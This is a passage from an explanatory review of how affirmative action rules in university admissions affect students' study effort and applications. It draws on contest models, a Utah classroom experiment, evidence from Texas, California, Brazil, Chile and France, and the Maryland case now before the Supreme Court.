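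They then tested a simplified version with fixed admission thresholds on 602 laboratory subjects. Total net payoff rose by 18.9 percent, close to the predicted 20 percent. Some subjects just above the pooled range chose to stop working and join the lottery, which cost them a little money and lowered the average payoff of higher-ability subjects by 1.7 percent.

The gain comes entirely from students no longer preparing. In the simulation, the pooled 63 percent do no preparation. That is an improvement if they had been memorizing test tricks in a cram school, which is the case Krishna and colleagues have in mind, but it could be seriously harmful if they had been learning algebra. The model also assumes that students control their scores exactly and agree on which colleges are best, although a richer simulation with luck and retakes gave the same result. The policy isn't aimed at any group,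 so it helps disadvantaged students only to the extent that they are in the pool. It does nothing for a disadvantaged student who narrowly misses Istanbul's best university.

### Choosing a design

The first two views are therefore largely compatible. As the first view predicts, a fixed bonus that more than closes the gap weakens effort, and an oversized proportional bonus can do the same. The second view is right about separate competition and about bonuses that roughly match the disadvantage. Lotteries and pooling differ because they can be designed to reduce effort and can leave students better off. Chowdhury, Esteve-González and Mukherjee (2023), in *Heterogeneity, leveling the playing field, and affirmative action in contests*, note that most contest models assume a designer who wants to maximize effort, which is a doubtful aim when the effort is wasteful.

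A policy-maker has to know the size of the cost gap to set a bonus well. In the two-student contest, doubling the high-cost student's score works because her costs are double her rival's. If a point cost her $500 instead of $800, doubling her score would cut her average effort from 32 points to 25 and her rival's from 40 to 31. Separate competition would raise their average efforts to 40 and 50 without requiring an estimate of anyone's costs.

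A quota does require knowing how many people in each group will apply. If only one high-cost student applies for the reserved seat, she gets it without any effort. The quota itself may reduce this problem by attracting more applicants. *Affirmative Action and Retaliation in Experimental Contests* (Fallucchi and Quercia, 2018) found that reserving part of a prize for disadvantaged players drew more of them into a contest without driving others away. The groups' shares also determine how much a quota tightens competition for everyone else, as they did under demographic parity.

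Selectivity also matters, as it did in Coate and Loury's argument. Krishna and Tarasov argue in *Affirmative Action* that the best policy differs between countries for a related reason. In their model, preferences select better students but have a harmful effect on effort. The gain from selection outweighs that harm where education is expensive and places are easy to get, as in the United States, but not where education is cheap and places are scarce, as in India. This fits poorly with the contest models in which quotas work because places are scarce, which is a reason to look at what students did when real rules changed.

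## Evidence on study effort and applications

Nobody can randomly assign real applicants to different admissions rules, and universities rarely change only one thing at a time. Cotton and colleagues therefore tested their model of quotas by running a small contest in ten Utah schools. They published the experiment in 2022, and the figures below come from the longer version they circulated in 2016.

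### A quota for younger pupils

The 992 pupils were in grades five to eight. They first sat an old paper from the AMC8, a national mathematics competition with 25 multiple-choice questions. About two weeks later they sat the current paper, and the top 30 percent in each contest won between $4 and $34. For ten days between the two tests, pupils could practise on a website with 125 past questions and worked solutions. The site recorded which pupils used it and for how long.

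Seventh graders were matched with eighth graders and fifth graders with sixth graders, and the younger grade in each pair represented the disadvantaged group. Each pupil was randomly assigned to one of two rules. Either both grades competed for the same prizes, or each grade had a proportional quota of them. Every pupil received a sheet showing her own practice score, the spread of her rivals' scores and the list of prizes.

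| | Younger grade, no quota | Younger grade, quota | Older grade, no quota | Older grade, quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the practice website | 7% | 16% | 10% | 14% |
| Average minutes on the website | 3.0 | 8.6 | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| Average questions attempted there | 1.3 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Final exam score, out of 25 | 8.1 | 8.8 | 8.6 | 8.5 |

These averages adjust for practice scores and school, and they include the large majority of pupils who never opened the website. With the quota, younger pupils were more than twice as likely to use the site and spent almost three times as long on it. They also scored 0.6 questions higher, about a fifth of a standard deviation. They attempted more questions too, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Older pupils didn't have to compete with the weaker younger ones under the quota, but they didn't do detectably less work or score detectably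 worse.

As the contest model predicts, the results were split in a way that the averages do not show. In the middle half of the seventh-grade score distribution, results were 17 to 43 percent of a standard deviation better with the quota than without it, but at the very top they were worse. Eighth graders showed the opposite pattern, but the differences were small and the evidence for them is weak. The gap between the two grades shrank from 0.44 standard deviations to 0.09 with the quota, and from 0.50 to 0.37 without it.

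It is less clear that the younger pupils learned more mathematics. Only about 16 percent of them used the website under the quota. If practice there explained the whole rise in scores, each user would have had to answer about four more questions correctly, a gain of more than a standard deviation. Users across the whole experiment averaged only 44 minutes on the site. Much of the rise must have had other causes, perhaps studying with other materials or concentrating harder during the exam. Cotton and colleagues accept that exam-day concentration, which does not count as effort here, may explain part of it.

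Among the younger pupils, 16.7 percent of those without the quota and 10.6 percent of those with it missed the final exam. The absentees without the quota had lower practice scores than the absentees with it, so their absence probably raised their group's average exam score and made the quota look slightly less effective than it was.

### Age as a stand-in for race or class

Seventh graders trail eighth graders for an obvious and temporary reason. Children are used to competing in age groups, so a separate prize for the younger ones doesn't insult anyone. A racial quota, however, might make students wonder whether others will think they deserved their seats. Cotton and colleagues chose age partly to exclude "stereotype threat", the worry that failing will confirm a low opinion of one's group. Fewer than 1 percent of the pupils in the partner schools were Black. This makes the experiment a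 cleaner test of incentives, but it can't show whether incentives would outweigh the effects that the design excluded.

The theory also concerns a different disadvantage, in which each step of preparation takes some students more effort or money. The younger pupils mainly had a lower starting point, because they had studied mathematics for a year less. The practice website was free to everyone, so no family could buy an advantage on it.

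Cotton and colleagues found that Black and Hispanic eighth graders in the United States trail white and Asian eighth graders by substantially more than the seventh graders in their study trailed the eighth graders. A wider gap means there is more discouragement for a quota to relieve, but also that two weeks of practice would bring fewer students within reach of a prize.

The short time span is a bigger problem than the small prizes. Cotton and colleagues roughly calculate that the payment per hour of study was somewhat below the hourly return on four years of high-school work through a college education, but of a similar order of magnitude. A twelve-year-old may work hard for ten days for a possible $34, but that is little evidence of whether she would do so for four years for a university place she may never have thought about.

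### Three states after a court ruling

The best evidence from real admissions comes from Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. In 1996 a federal appeals court barred public universities in these states from considering race. In June 2003 the Supreme Court ruled in *Grutter v. Bollinger* that universities could weigh race as one factor among many but could not use quotas. The University of Texas at Austin announced the same day that it intended to consider race again. *Affirmative Action and Precollege Human Capital* (Akhtari, Bau and Laliberté, 2024) studies how high-school students responded.

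They used average SAT scores by race, state and year, grades from one large urban district, a survey of Texas high-school seniors from before and after the ruling, and Texas school records linked to applications to universities in the state. With the school records, they compared the change among Black and Hispanic students with the change among white students in Texas. This comparison measures the racial gap, which would also narrow if white students did worse. The SAT data also covered other states, so they could compare each group with the same group in those states. As a further check, they built a weighted mix of other states whose combined scores had closely followed those of the three states before 2003.

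The working paper *Affirmative Action and Pre-College Human Capital* (Akhtari, Bau and Laliberté, 2020) reported the percentage of each gap that the ruling closed. The table lists those percentages beside the size of the gaps.

| | Gap before the ruling | Estimated narrowing | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT mathematics score | 91 points | 4.2 points | 5% |
| School grades, one district | 4.9 points | 0.9 points | 18% |
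| Applications to selective Texas universities, per 100 students | 15 | 2 | 13% |
| School attendance rate | 2 percentage points | 0.2 percentage points | 8% |

The figures are fairly close to those in the published version. Its supplement, the *Online Appendix for "Affirmative Action and Pre-College Human Capital"*, gives the same 5 percent for SAT mathematics and 18 percent for grades. It also reports a rise in applications of 2.1 per 100 students outside Houston and Dallas, close to the figure for the whole state. The attendance figure is the least settled. An earlier draft, Akhtari, Bau and Laliberté (2019), gave 13 percent, and the 2020 paper gave 8. Either way the effect is tiny, between a quarter and a half of a school day a year.

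Relative to the same groups in other states, SAT mathematics scores rose by 8 points for Black and Hispanic students and by 4 points for white students. The correction may have helped white students too, if they were responding to tougher competition or learning from classmates who had started to work harder. But if something unrelated improved mathematics teaching in these states, only the 4-point difference between the groups can be attributed to the ruling. Verbal scores didn't change for either group. The three states had been falling behind the rest of the country before 2003. Allowing for that trend raises the estimate for minority students from 8 points to 20, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

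The survey suggests that the students themselves did the extra work. Minority students spent about 10 percent more time on homework after the ruling, or roughly seven extra minutes a day. Akhtari and colleagues found no sign that parents or school counsellors had changed their behaviour.

The gains were concentrated among students with higher sixth-grade scores. Outside Houston and Dallas, minority students in the top fifth sent 5.2 more applications to selective universities per 100 students, relative to white students with similar scores. The increase was 3.6 in the next fifth, 1.6 in the middle fifth and less than half an application in each of the two lowest. Black students responded more strongly than Hispanic students.

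These students had more reason to work than before, because *p*₁ − *p*₀ had risen for them. Akhtari and colleagues estimated how much a student's prospects of admission improved with each step up the distribution of sixth-grade scores. After the ruling, the gain from each step grew more for minority students than for white students, mainly in the top fifth of scores, and hardly changed in the bottom half. The district's grades fit this pattern less well. Minority students with the best eighth-grade records improved most, by 1.4 points, but those with the weakest improved by 0.9, and the difference could be due to chance.

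The Utah experiment supported the prediction that the best students in a favoured group ease off, but Akhtari and colleagues found no group of minority students who worked less. The reason may be that Texas had, since 1997, guaranteed a place at any of its public universities to students in the top tenth of their high-school class. Many of the students most likely to ease off after the ruling already had a guaranteed place, so the ruling couldn't make their admission any more secure.

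### Weaker and opposite results elsewhere

California made the reverse change in 1996, when its voters banned racial preferences at public universities. The class that entered in 1998 was the first admitted under the ban. Berkeley's admission rate for minority applicants fell from 52 percent in the three years before the ban to 25 percent in the three years after. *The effect of banning affirmative action on human capital accumulation prior to college entry* (Antonovics and Backes, 2014) compared SAT scores and school grades in California with those in other states and found little evidence that achievement fell or that the racial gap widened.

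One reason may be that the University of California didn't switch to a plain race-blind rule. Antonovics and Backes describe how its more selective campuses gave less weight to the SAT and more to school grades and family background in order to admit more minority students. The university also expanded its outreach to minority students. The incentive to study therefore fell less than the ban alone would suggest, and students may have shifted some effort from test preparation to schoolwork. The Texas study offers slight evidence of the same effect. When Akhtari and colleagues added the states that introduced bans during the study period, the estimated benefit of affirmative action for minority students' SAT mathematics scores fell from 8.0 points to 6.2. They note that this estimate compares affirmative action with whatever policies universities adopted in its place.

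Statistical noise may also explain some of the difference. A state's average SAT score varies randomly from year to year. Antonovics and Backes allowed for this by repeating their calculation as if each of the other states had passed the ban, then checking whether California stood out. This is sensible when only one state is affected, but it makes small effects hard to detect, and the relative gain in the Texas study was only about 4 points on a test scored from 200 to 800. Students in the first classes after the ban had also spent part of high school expecting the old rule. Two earlier studies of bans, by Furstenberg and by Caldwell, did find that the racial gap in test scores grew, and Caldwell's also found that minority students studied less.

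Results from Brazil are mixed. *Using Brazil's Racial Continuum to Examine the Short-Term Effects of Affirmative Action* cites a 2005 study by Ferman and Assunção, who found that Black secondary students had lower scores on a proficiency exam in states where a university had racial quotas. They took this as a sign that quotas reduced effort. This is plausible given the size of the first quotas, since Rio de Janeiro's state university reserved half of its seats in 2003 for local public-school students and Black students. But a 2005 study could follow pupils for only a year or two after the first quotas. Black students' average scores can also change without anyone studying less, if a quota changes which pupils describe themselves as Black.

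*Redistribution Without Distortion* (Estevan, Gall and Morin, 2019) studied a programme at one large Brazilian university. According to Akhtari and colleagues, it found little effect on test preparation. That result would fit a correction that raises students' chances by about the same amount whether or not they study.

A 2012 national law required Brazil's federal universities to reserve seats for public-school students, with sub-quotas for low-income and Black applicants. Some universities already had quotas and had to expand them by different amounts, so *Shifting Pathways* (Mello, Melo and Santos, 2026) compares municipalities where the number of reserved seats grew a lot with municipalities where it grew less. Where reserved seats grew more, 2.7 percent more of the targeted students finished high school and 5.1 percent more took the national entrance exam. Among students the law did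 not favour, high-school completion didn't change but 2.6 percent fewer took the exam.

In those last two figures, the discouragement effect seems to weaken in one group and appear in the other. But the figures measure whether students stayed in the competition, not how hard they worked once in it. Mello and colleagues found the same general pattern with other statistical methods, but the sizes of the effects varied.

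### What students believe about their chances

The models mostly assume that students know their chances of admission. In the Utah experiment that was nearly true, because every pupil had a sheet describing the competition. The 2003 ruling also drew wide attention in Texas, where every letter to the editor in the *Austin American-Statesman* five days later was about the case. Even so, a student who knew that race counted again would not have known how much it affected her own chances.

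California's students probably also knew about their state's ban, which the *Los Angeles Times* mentioned in more than 900 articles over five years. They were less likely to know how each campus had adjusted its other criteria to compensate. Some may have overestimated how much their chances had fallen, and others may have assumed that little had changed.

The clearest case of a correction failing because of mistaken beliefs comes from Chile, where Tincani and co-authors studied a programme that guaranteed university admission to students in the top 15 percent of their high-school class. According to Akhtari and colleagues' summary, students prepared less because they were overconfident about their rank.

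Overconfidence can lead a student to study less. Suppose, as before, that a seat is worth $40,000 to her and a year of extra study costs her $5,000. Before the guarantee, she thinks studying would raise her chance of admission from 5 to 20 percent, which is worth $6,000, so she studies. She is just outside the top 15 percent of her class, so after the guarantee, studying would actually raise her chance from 20 to 60 percent, which is worth $16,000. But she believes she is comfortably inside the top 15 percent and that studying would only raise her chance from 90 to 97 percent. That seems worth $2,800, less than the cost of studying, so she stops and probably misses the seat.

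Overconfidence can also raise effort, as when a student in the middle of the class wrongly thinks she is just outside the top 15 percent. The guarantee may then lead her to work for a seat she has almost no chance of winning. Whether overconfidence lowers average effort therefore depends on how many students think they are already safe. Telling students their rank should make those who wrongly think they are safe work more, and those who wrongly think they are close work less. Such mistakes are easy to make under a class-rank rule because a student may know her own grades but not her classmates'.

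Corrections can also change students' ambitions and whether they feel welcome, apart from how they estimate their odds of admission. Akhtari and colleagues suggest that minority students who see more people like themselves admitted may raise their ambitions, or decide that selective universities want them. Antonovics and Backes raise the possibility that a ban makes minority students feel unwelcome and prepare less. Either effect could reach students far from the cut-off, which might explain why grades in the Texas district improved even among students with weak records.

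### Distance from the cut-off

Bodoh-Creed and Hickman (2018) estimated a model of the whole American admissions market and used it to predict how students would behave under a different rule. Akhtari and colleagues report that, in this model, a race-blind rule would lead minority students with a low cost of effort to prepare more and those with a higher cost to prepare less. This is the reverse of the Utah pattern, as expected, because the Utah study examines the effect of adding a correction rather than removing one.

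The agreement between the two studies is weaker support than it seems, because both start from nearly the same theory, in which many students compete for seats of varying quality. Using such a model to estimate how students would respond to an untried rule requires assuming that they understand the rule and the competition and choose their best response. The Chilean students would not have met that assumption. Akhtari and colleagues' comparisons don't depend on it, but they can only describe changes that have happened.

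The two approaches seem to differ on who gains. In the contest model, the encouragement goes to minority students who find studying moderately or very difficult, while in Texas it went mostly to students in the top half of earlier scores. Much of this difference comes from which students are in the middle of the competition. The model has a seat of some kind for everyone who competes, so everyone has a rival just ahead. In Texas, the ruling mattered only at universities that chose among applicants, and students in the bottom fifth of sixth-grade scores sent those universities about one application per hundred students. The middle of the field competing for those seats was therefore near the top of the state's students as a whole.

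Distance from the cut-off may also help to explain why Ferman and Assunção's result was negative. A quota that covers half of a university's seats can put the stronger students in the favoured group so far above the cut-off that extra study barely improves their chances of admission. In Texas, race was one consideration among many, and only for seats that the class-rank guarantee had not already filled, so it could give a good student a realistic chance of a place without guaranteeing it. Nobody has compared the two policies in a way that would confirm this explanation, and the studies also differ in their exams, students and methods.

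### Where students apply

Applying to a university takes much less work than preparing for it, so a smaller chance of admission can justify applying. Applying is worthwhile when the chance of a seat, multiplied by the seat's value, exceeds the cost of the application. If the seat is worth $40,000 more than the student's next-best option and an application costs $200 in fees and time, a chance of half a percent is enough. At that value, a fall in the chance of admission to Berkeley from 52 to 25 percent would still leave the average minority applicant with an expected gain of $10,000 before the cost of applying.

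By that reasoning, California's ban should have deterred few applicants, and that seems to be what happened. Card and Krueger (2005) looked at where students in California and Texas sent their SAT scores before and after those states ended racial preferences in the 1990s. Highly qualified Black and Hispanic students were as likely as before to send their scores to selective public universities. Antonovics and Backes also describe the response of applications in California as limited.

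The increase in Texas after 2003 is then harder to explain. Some students had probably thought they had no chance of admission until they heard about the ruling. Others may have prepared better after the ruling and applied as a result. The timing gives some support to this second explanation. Outside Houston and Dallas, the gap in applications narrowed by 1.0 per 100 students among those already in high school when the ruling came, and by 2.1 among those who started afterwards and had longer to prepare. Card and Krueger's result is compatible with this, because they studied students strong enough to have a good chance under either rule, while the top fifth in Texas includes many whose chances were less secure.

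Application patterns differ when students can apply to only a few universities and only some universities adopt a correction. Suppose two equally attractive universities have 100 seats each, and each student can apply to only one. Group A has 300 students and group B has 100, and half of each group applies to each university. Each university admits 90 students from group A and 10 from group B, so the chance of a seat is 60 percent in group A and 20 percent in group B.

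Now the first university reserves 30 seats for group B and the second changes nothing. If the same students applied to each university as last year, the first would admit 20 more students from group B and the second would still admit 10. But everyone in group B is now better off applying to the first university, where their chance of a seat is 30 percent even if all 100 of them apply. The second university therefore ends up with no students from group B. Some students in group A switch to the second university, until their chance of a seat is about 57 percent at both. Group B gains 10 seats in total, half the gain the first university would report if it counted only its own class.

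Real students don't sort themselves so completely, since they also care about distance, cost and field of study. Texas had this kind of split after 2003, because Texas A&M announced that it would not consider race. Akhtari and colleagues found that minority students' chances of admission rose at the University of Texas at Austin, the University of Houston and Texas Tech, but they found no clear rise at Texas A&M. They didn't find the collapse that the example predicts for the university without a correction.

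In Brazil, students outside the favoured groups moved to universities that the quota law didn't cover. Mello and colleagues found that these students' enrolment fell by 7.3 percent at federal universities and rose by 5.8 percent at private ones. About as many went to college as before, but more went to less selective ones, and 4 percent more graduated on time. A study that followed only applicants to federal universities would have shown these students losing places there, but not enrolling elsewhere.

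In June 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against the race-conscious admissions policies of Harvard and the University of North Carolina, extending a ban like California's to nearly all American colleges. If the Texas pattern holds, any effect on preparation will take several years to appear in full. The students applying in the autumn of 2026 are the first to have started ninth grade after the ruling. Researchers will lack the comparison that made the Texas study possible, because the ruling took effect in every state at once. The nearest substitute may be the states that had banned racial preferences years earlier, where the ruling changed little at public universities.

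## Corrections based on class rank, income or declared identity

After the 2023 ruling against Harvard and the University of North Carolina, American colleges can still consider almost anything about an applicant except race itself. Many now rely on class rank, family income, neighbourhood or personal essays, all of which correlate with race. Families can change some of these, for instance by switching schools, so these corrections create incentives that racial preferences mostly didn't.

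### How far the law allows proxies

The 2023 ruling let colleges keep considering what an applicant's background shows about broader qualities, but the line between that and a disguised racial preference is unclear. Fortune's *DOJ accuses Duke law school of favoring Black applicants over white and* (2026) reported in August that the Justice Department had accused Duke University's law school of using personal essays and first-generation status as stand-ins for race. Duke said it was reviewing the accusation and was committed to following the law.

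The Supreme Court has now taken a case about a rule that does not mention race. Montgomery County, Maryland, fills four selective middle schools by lottery. The district screens every pupil, compares their test scores only with those of pupils from elementary schools with similar poverty levels, and draws at random among those who qualify, according to the Montgomery County Board of Education's *Brief in Opposition* (2026). A parents' group says the district designed the rule to reduce the number of Asian American pupils, who are clustered in low-poverty schools. According to the Association for Education Fairness' *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026), pupils from the lowest-poverty schools had to reach the district's 93rd percentile in mathematics to enter the lottery for the science programme, while those from the highest-poverty schools had to reach the 60th. The board replies that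 it adopted the lottery because it could not hold its entrance exam during the pandemic.

KSL's *US Supreme Court to hear Maryland case involving race in school admissions* reports that the trial judge dismissed the lawsuit partly because Asian American pupils made up a larger share of those admitted than of those who applied. This comparison does not show whether a group lost seats under a new rule. Suppose a group makes up 30 percent of applicants, and a new rule cuts its share of seats from 45 percent to 35. The group has lost more than a fifth of its seats, but its share of seats still exceeds its share of applicants. The parents say federal appeals courts covering Maryland and Massachusetts would reject a lawsuit over such a rule whatever the officials' motives, while those covering New York and Pennsylvania could let it proceed. The board denies that the courts disagree.

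On October 19, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether someone who challenges a neutral rule must show that the group as a whole received a smaller share of places than its share of applicants. According to the docket for *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* (2026), the parents' main brief is due by December 10 and the board's by January 19, 2027. As of late November, the docket listed no date for oral argument, but KSL expects a ruling by the end of June. If the parents win, the lower courts will still have to decide whether the county meant to discriminate.

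### How a group-blind correction weakens incentives

Suppose a college wants to admit more students from a group but is not allowed to consider group membership. *Color-Blind Affirmative Action* (Fryer, Loury and Yuret, 2003) shows that the college does best by giving extra weight to traits that the group's members are more likely than other applicants to have.

For example, a college might predict how well applicants will do by adding their test scores and grades, each out of 100. One applicant has 90 on the test and 70 in grades, for a total of 160, and another has 70 and 85, for a total of 155. If the disadvantaged group trails badly on the test but only slightly in grades, the college can help it by counting grades twice. The totals become 230 and 240, so the second applicant is admitted instead of the first.

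The new formula also changes what students work on. If an hour of study adds either 3 points to a test score or 2 points to grades, studying for the test was the better choice under the old formula. The new formula counts those 2 grade points as 4, so students switch to schoolwork. Each hour then adds 2 points to their predicted performance instead of 3.

In Fryer and colleagues' general version, the weight on each input is

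β + θγ

where β measures how well the input predicts performance, γ measures how well it predicts membership of the group, and θ rises with the number of group members the college wants. A college that may consider race uses β alone and sets a lower cut-off for the group. It therefore rewards the same work in the same proportions for everybody.

When the college sees only one measure of preparation, it has nothing to reweight. Any group-blind rule then has balanced error rates, so the groups' admission rates can differ only because their base rates differ:

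gap in admission rates = gap in base rates × gain from qualifying

In the earlier example with two groups of 100 applicants, half of group A and a fifth of group B were qualified, and qualifying raised a student's chance of a seat by 60 percentage points. The gap in admission rates was 0.3 × 60, or 18 points. With the same applicants, the college has to halve the gain from qualifying to halve the gap, and has to give qualified and unqualified students the same chance, as in a lottery, to eliminate it. The quotas in that example kept most of the gain in both groups.

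The lottery would also admit far fewer qualified students than the quotas. It would replace about 48 of the 82 students who passed the test, while the quotas would replace 9. The number of qualified students admitted would fall from 56 to about 29 under the lottery and to 50 under the quotas.

Chan and Eyster (2003), in *Does Banning Affirmative Action Lower College Student Quality?*, reached this conclusion independently. In their model, a college values both quality and diversity but can rank applicants on only one measure. If racial preferences are banned, the college makes admission partly random, either by holding a lottery or by ignoring differences between scores, which has much the same effect. The ban can therefore lower the average quality of the class, contrary to what its supporters usually expect. This result depends on the college still wanting diversity after the ban, since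 otherwise it would admit the highest scorers.

Chan and Eyster treat applicants' preparation as fixed, while Fryer and colleagues let it respond to incentives. The next table applies Fryer and colleagues' equations to the same example. A seat is worth $40,000. Preparation costs are spread evenly between zero and $24,000 among the half of group A and the fifth of group B with the lowest costs.

| Gap in admission rates that the college accepts | 18 points (no correction) | 9 points | 4.5 points | 1 point |
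|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in the chance of a seat from qualifying | 60 points | 42 points | 30 points | 14 points |
| Share of group A qualified | 50% | 35% | 25% | 12% |
| Share of group B qualified | 20% | 14% | 10% | 5% |

Halving the gap no longer requires halving the reward, because the base rates move closer together as both groups prepare less. But as the target approaches equal admission rates, the share of students who prepare approaches zero in both groups. Exactly equal rates are impossible in this model. If nobody prepared, the groups would look identical and the college would go back to picking the best applicants. Students with low costs would then start preparing again, and because more of them are in group A, the gap would return.

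The proof assumes that no admissions rule could make preparation worthwhile for students whose preparation costs are more typical of group B than of group A. A more important limit is that the college can see only preparation. If group B is also poorer, and the college can also see income, it can favour low-income applicants and still reward preparation fully among them. It then doesn't need a lottery, provided that families can't easily disguise their income.

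### What avoiding race costs

Fryer and colleagues also estimated how much a group-blind correction would lower students' predicted class rank at seven selective colleges, using records of students who entered in 1989. They supposed that each college had to drop half of these students while keeping the same percentage of Black students. Compared with ignoring diversity altogether, considering race lowered the average predicted rank of the remaining students by 0.2 to 2.2 percent, while a race-blind selection lowered it by 1.4 to 14.7 percent. Fryer and colleagues describe the second loss as four to five times the first, though the ratio at individual colleges ranges from about 4 to 13.

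The formulas behind these figures gave SAT mathematics scores a negative weight at six of the seven colleges. At one college, an extra 100 points in mathematics predicted a class rank 7.7 percentiles higher, but also lowered the estimated probability that a student was Black by 12 percentage points. The best group-blind formula therefore subtracted 5.4 points for every such increase. Applicants who knew this would deliberately miss questions, so no college could announce such a formula. A rule that never penalized a higher score would be even less efficient.

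The formulas also affected groups they weren't aimed at. At another of the colleges, 175 Asian students kept their places under the race-conscious rule and 126 under the group-blind one. A college can hurt one minority by choosing proxies that help another, which is the kind of harm the Maryland parents allege. The estimates come from enrolled students, not applicants, and Fryer and colleagues warn that this could distort the weights.

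In *The Efficiency of Race-Neutral Alternatives to Race-Based Affirmative Action*, Ellison and Pathak (2021) studied a group-blind correction at Chicago's selective high schools, which had replaced racial quotas with the address-based tiers described earlier. They defined the system's efficiency as the share of the drop in admitted students' scores that was needed to admit as many minority students. Efficiency was 24 percent at one of the top two schools and 20 percent at the other, so the tiers lowered scores four to five times as much as a racial quota would have.

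That is close to Fryer and colleagues' summary figure. The agreement may be partly luck, because one study simulated ideal formulas for colleges, the other evaluated a working system for teenagers, and the two measured different outcomes. Ellison and Pathak used scores at entry, which understate what poor students can do if richer ones have had more coaching. They found that the tiers admitted fewer low-income students than racial quotas would have, even though the city designed the tiers around economic disadvantage. The tiers classify applicants by neighbourhood, and the students who win a neighbourhood's seats may be among its better-off residents.

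Neither study allows for changes in applicants' behaviour. Fryer and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound for that reason. Whether the estimate is a lower bound in practice depends on whether students respond to a proxy by preparing less, preparing differently or acquiring the proxy.

Banning one input can also change whether others should be used. Liang, Lu and Mu's *Algorithm Design* (2023) models a regulator who cares about both accuracy and fairness and decides what information a decision-maker may use. If group membership is available, excluding another relevant input, such as a test score, makes every regulator of this kind worse off. If group membership is banned, some regulators would do better to exclude the test score too, which is one rationale for dropping test requirements.

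### Changing schools for a better class rank

Texas introduced its class-rank guarantee after the 1996 court ruling against considering race. The plan relies on segregation among Texas high schools, which means that admitting the top tenth of each school admits many Black and Hispanic students. It also gives a student just outside the top tenth of a strong school a reason to attend a weaker one.

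Suppose a strong school and a weak school each have 300 seniors, so that 30 students at each have guaranteed places. Three students ranked between 31st and 40th at the strong school would rank in the top 30 at the weak one. If they enroll there, they get guaranteed places, but the weak school still has only 30, so three of its own students lose theirs. The total number of guarantees the state reports stays about the same, so it doesn't show that some went to different students.

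In *Jockeying for Position*, Cullen, Long and Reback (2013) looked for such moves by comparing the schools that Texas students attended in eighth and tenth grade during the three years before and after the plan began. Among students who could improve their chances of reaching the top tenth by attending another available school, at least 5 percent chose a different high school to improve their class rank. An earlier version of the paper put the figure as high as 25 percent, so the existence of the response is more certain than its size. The students who responded were a limited part of the state's enrolment, since most students in the state had no realistic way to gain from switching.

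These students typically attended their neighbourhood high school instead of a more competitive magnet school, and few seem to have sought out a struggling school across town. Whatever their own race, they tended to push minority students out of the top tenth, which works against the plan.

In *The Top-Ten Way to Integrate High Schools*, Estevan, Gall, Legros and Newman make the case for letting students change schools in response to Texas's top ten percent plan. The plan rewards students for attending a school with weaker classmates, so it can draw students from advantaged families into schools they would otherwise avoid. They found that ethnic segregation in Texas high schools fell after the plan began. The newcomers could benefit every student in the weaker school, including the many who would not finish in the top tenth, if those students learn from stronger classmates or if the newcomers'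 parents press for better courses.

So the same move can take a university place from one disadvantaged student and improve the schooling of several others. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on how much classmates affect each other's schooling, and a student who moves only for the last year helps new classmates little.

The value of the guarantee also affects how many students change schools. In Texas it covered even the two flagship universities. When Fryer and colleagues wrote, Florida guaranteed the top fifth of each class a place in the state system, but not necessarily at the university of their choice, so a student who wanted the most selective campus had little reason to change schools.

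Percent plans may be weak corrections even before anyone moves. According to the review in *Quotas for scholarship recipients*, Daugherty, Martorell and McFarlin (2014) found that the Texas guarantee had no effect on the quality of the colleges minority students attended. Bleemer (2023) found that such plans did less for minority admissions than a flexible review that considers race, which did less than traditional racial preferences.

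From the 2013 admission round, Chile's centralized system gave bonus points, rather than guaranteed admission, to applicants whose grades exceeded the average of earlier graduating classes at their school. A student with an average of 6.0 on Chile's seven-point scale got no bonus at a school where earlier classes had averaged 6.0, but got one where they had averaged 5.2. Because the comparison was with earlier classes, a student could gain without outranking her current classmates. A school could also help all its current students by grading more generously, until the higher grades entered the average for earlier classes.

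Some students at selective schools responded by transferring to weaker ones for their final year. From the 2015 round, the universities based the bonus on every school an applicant had attended, so a last-minute transfer affected only part of it. To get the full bonus, a family had to send its child to the weaker school for all four years, which is a much greater sacrifice if the teaching there is worse, but also more useful for integration.

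### Scholarship quotas in France

Since 2019, each French programme's quota for students on need-based scholarships has been the percentage of its applicants who hold them plus 2 percentage points, with a minimum of 5 percent. A programme where 10 percent of applicants have scholarships therefore has a quota of 12 percent. In 2018, the first year of the quotas, regional officials set them at their discretion.

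Each programme ranks its applicants without knowing who has a scholarship. The Parcoursup software then moves scholarship students up the list until they make up at least the required share of applicants down to any position. With a quota of 12 percent, the first applicant must be a scholarship student, and there must be a second by the ninth position and a third by the seventeenth. A programme can meet its quota and still enroll no scholarship students if they all turn down their offers.

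*Quotas for scholarship recipients* compares scholarship students with otherwise similar students before the quotas (2014–2017) and after (2018–2020), separately for France's general, technological and vocational high-school tracks. It ranks programmes by the final-exam grades of the students they admit.

In the general track, scholarship students entered more selective programmes, by 0.04 standard deviations in 2018, 0.09 in 2019 and 0.14 in 2020. Students who would otherwise have entered programmes of middling selectivity gained most. There was no robust effect in the other two tracks. Scholarship students were also no more likely to enter higher education at all, which is unsurprising because most ordinary university courses in the country accept nearly everyone.

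The quotas changed the order of the waiting lists more than these averages suggest. In 2017, scholarship students had about the same chance of an offer from the preparatory classes for France's elite colleges as similar applicants to the same programmes. By 2020, their chance was 7 percentage points higher. Many students probably used such an advantage to enter a programme they preferred but that was no more selective. In a simulation using applications from 2016, the quotas changed the destination of 7.5 percent of scholarship students, who moved up by an average of 7.7 points on a 100-point scale of selectivity. Removing the extra 2 percentage points from the formula reduced the number of affected students by 42 percent.

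Applicants hardly responded to the quotas. Scholarship students didn't apply to more selective programmes, and even those with the best grades were no more likely to apply to the preparatory classes or engineering schools. This was true in 2018 and 2019, when the quotas were hidden, and in 2020, when Parcoursup displayed each programme's quota from the previous year. The estimates are precise enough to rule out more than a small effect on the selectivity of applications. Grades in the final high-school exam didn't change detectably either.

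The result for study effort is less informative than the one for applications. France cancelled the 2020 exams, so the comparison of grades covers only the two years in which the figures were hidden. Students who saw the figures in 2020 were also close to finishing high school. A published quota might still change how pupils study if they know about it from a younger age.

Even a student who understood the quotas had little reason to respond, because most scholarship students would have entered the same programme without them. The most prestigious programmes also had the lowest quotas, since fewer scholarship students applied to them. These low quotas may have discouraged some students, although even a low quota can help someone who is close to an offer. The French evidence is therefore a better guide to the effects of a mild correction than to what would happen if a programme reserved a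 third of its offers.

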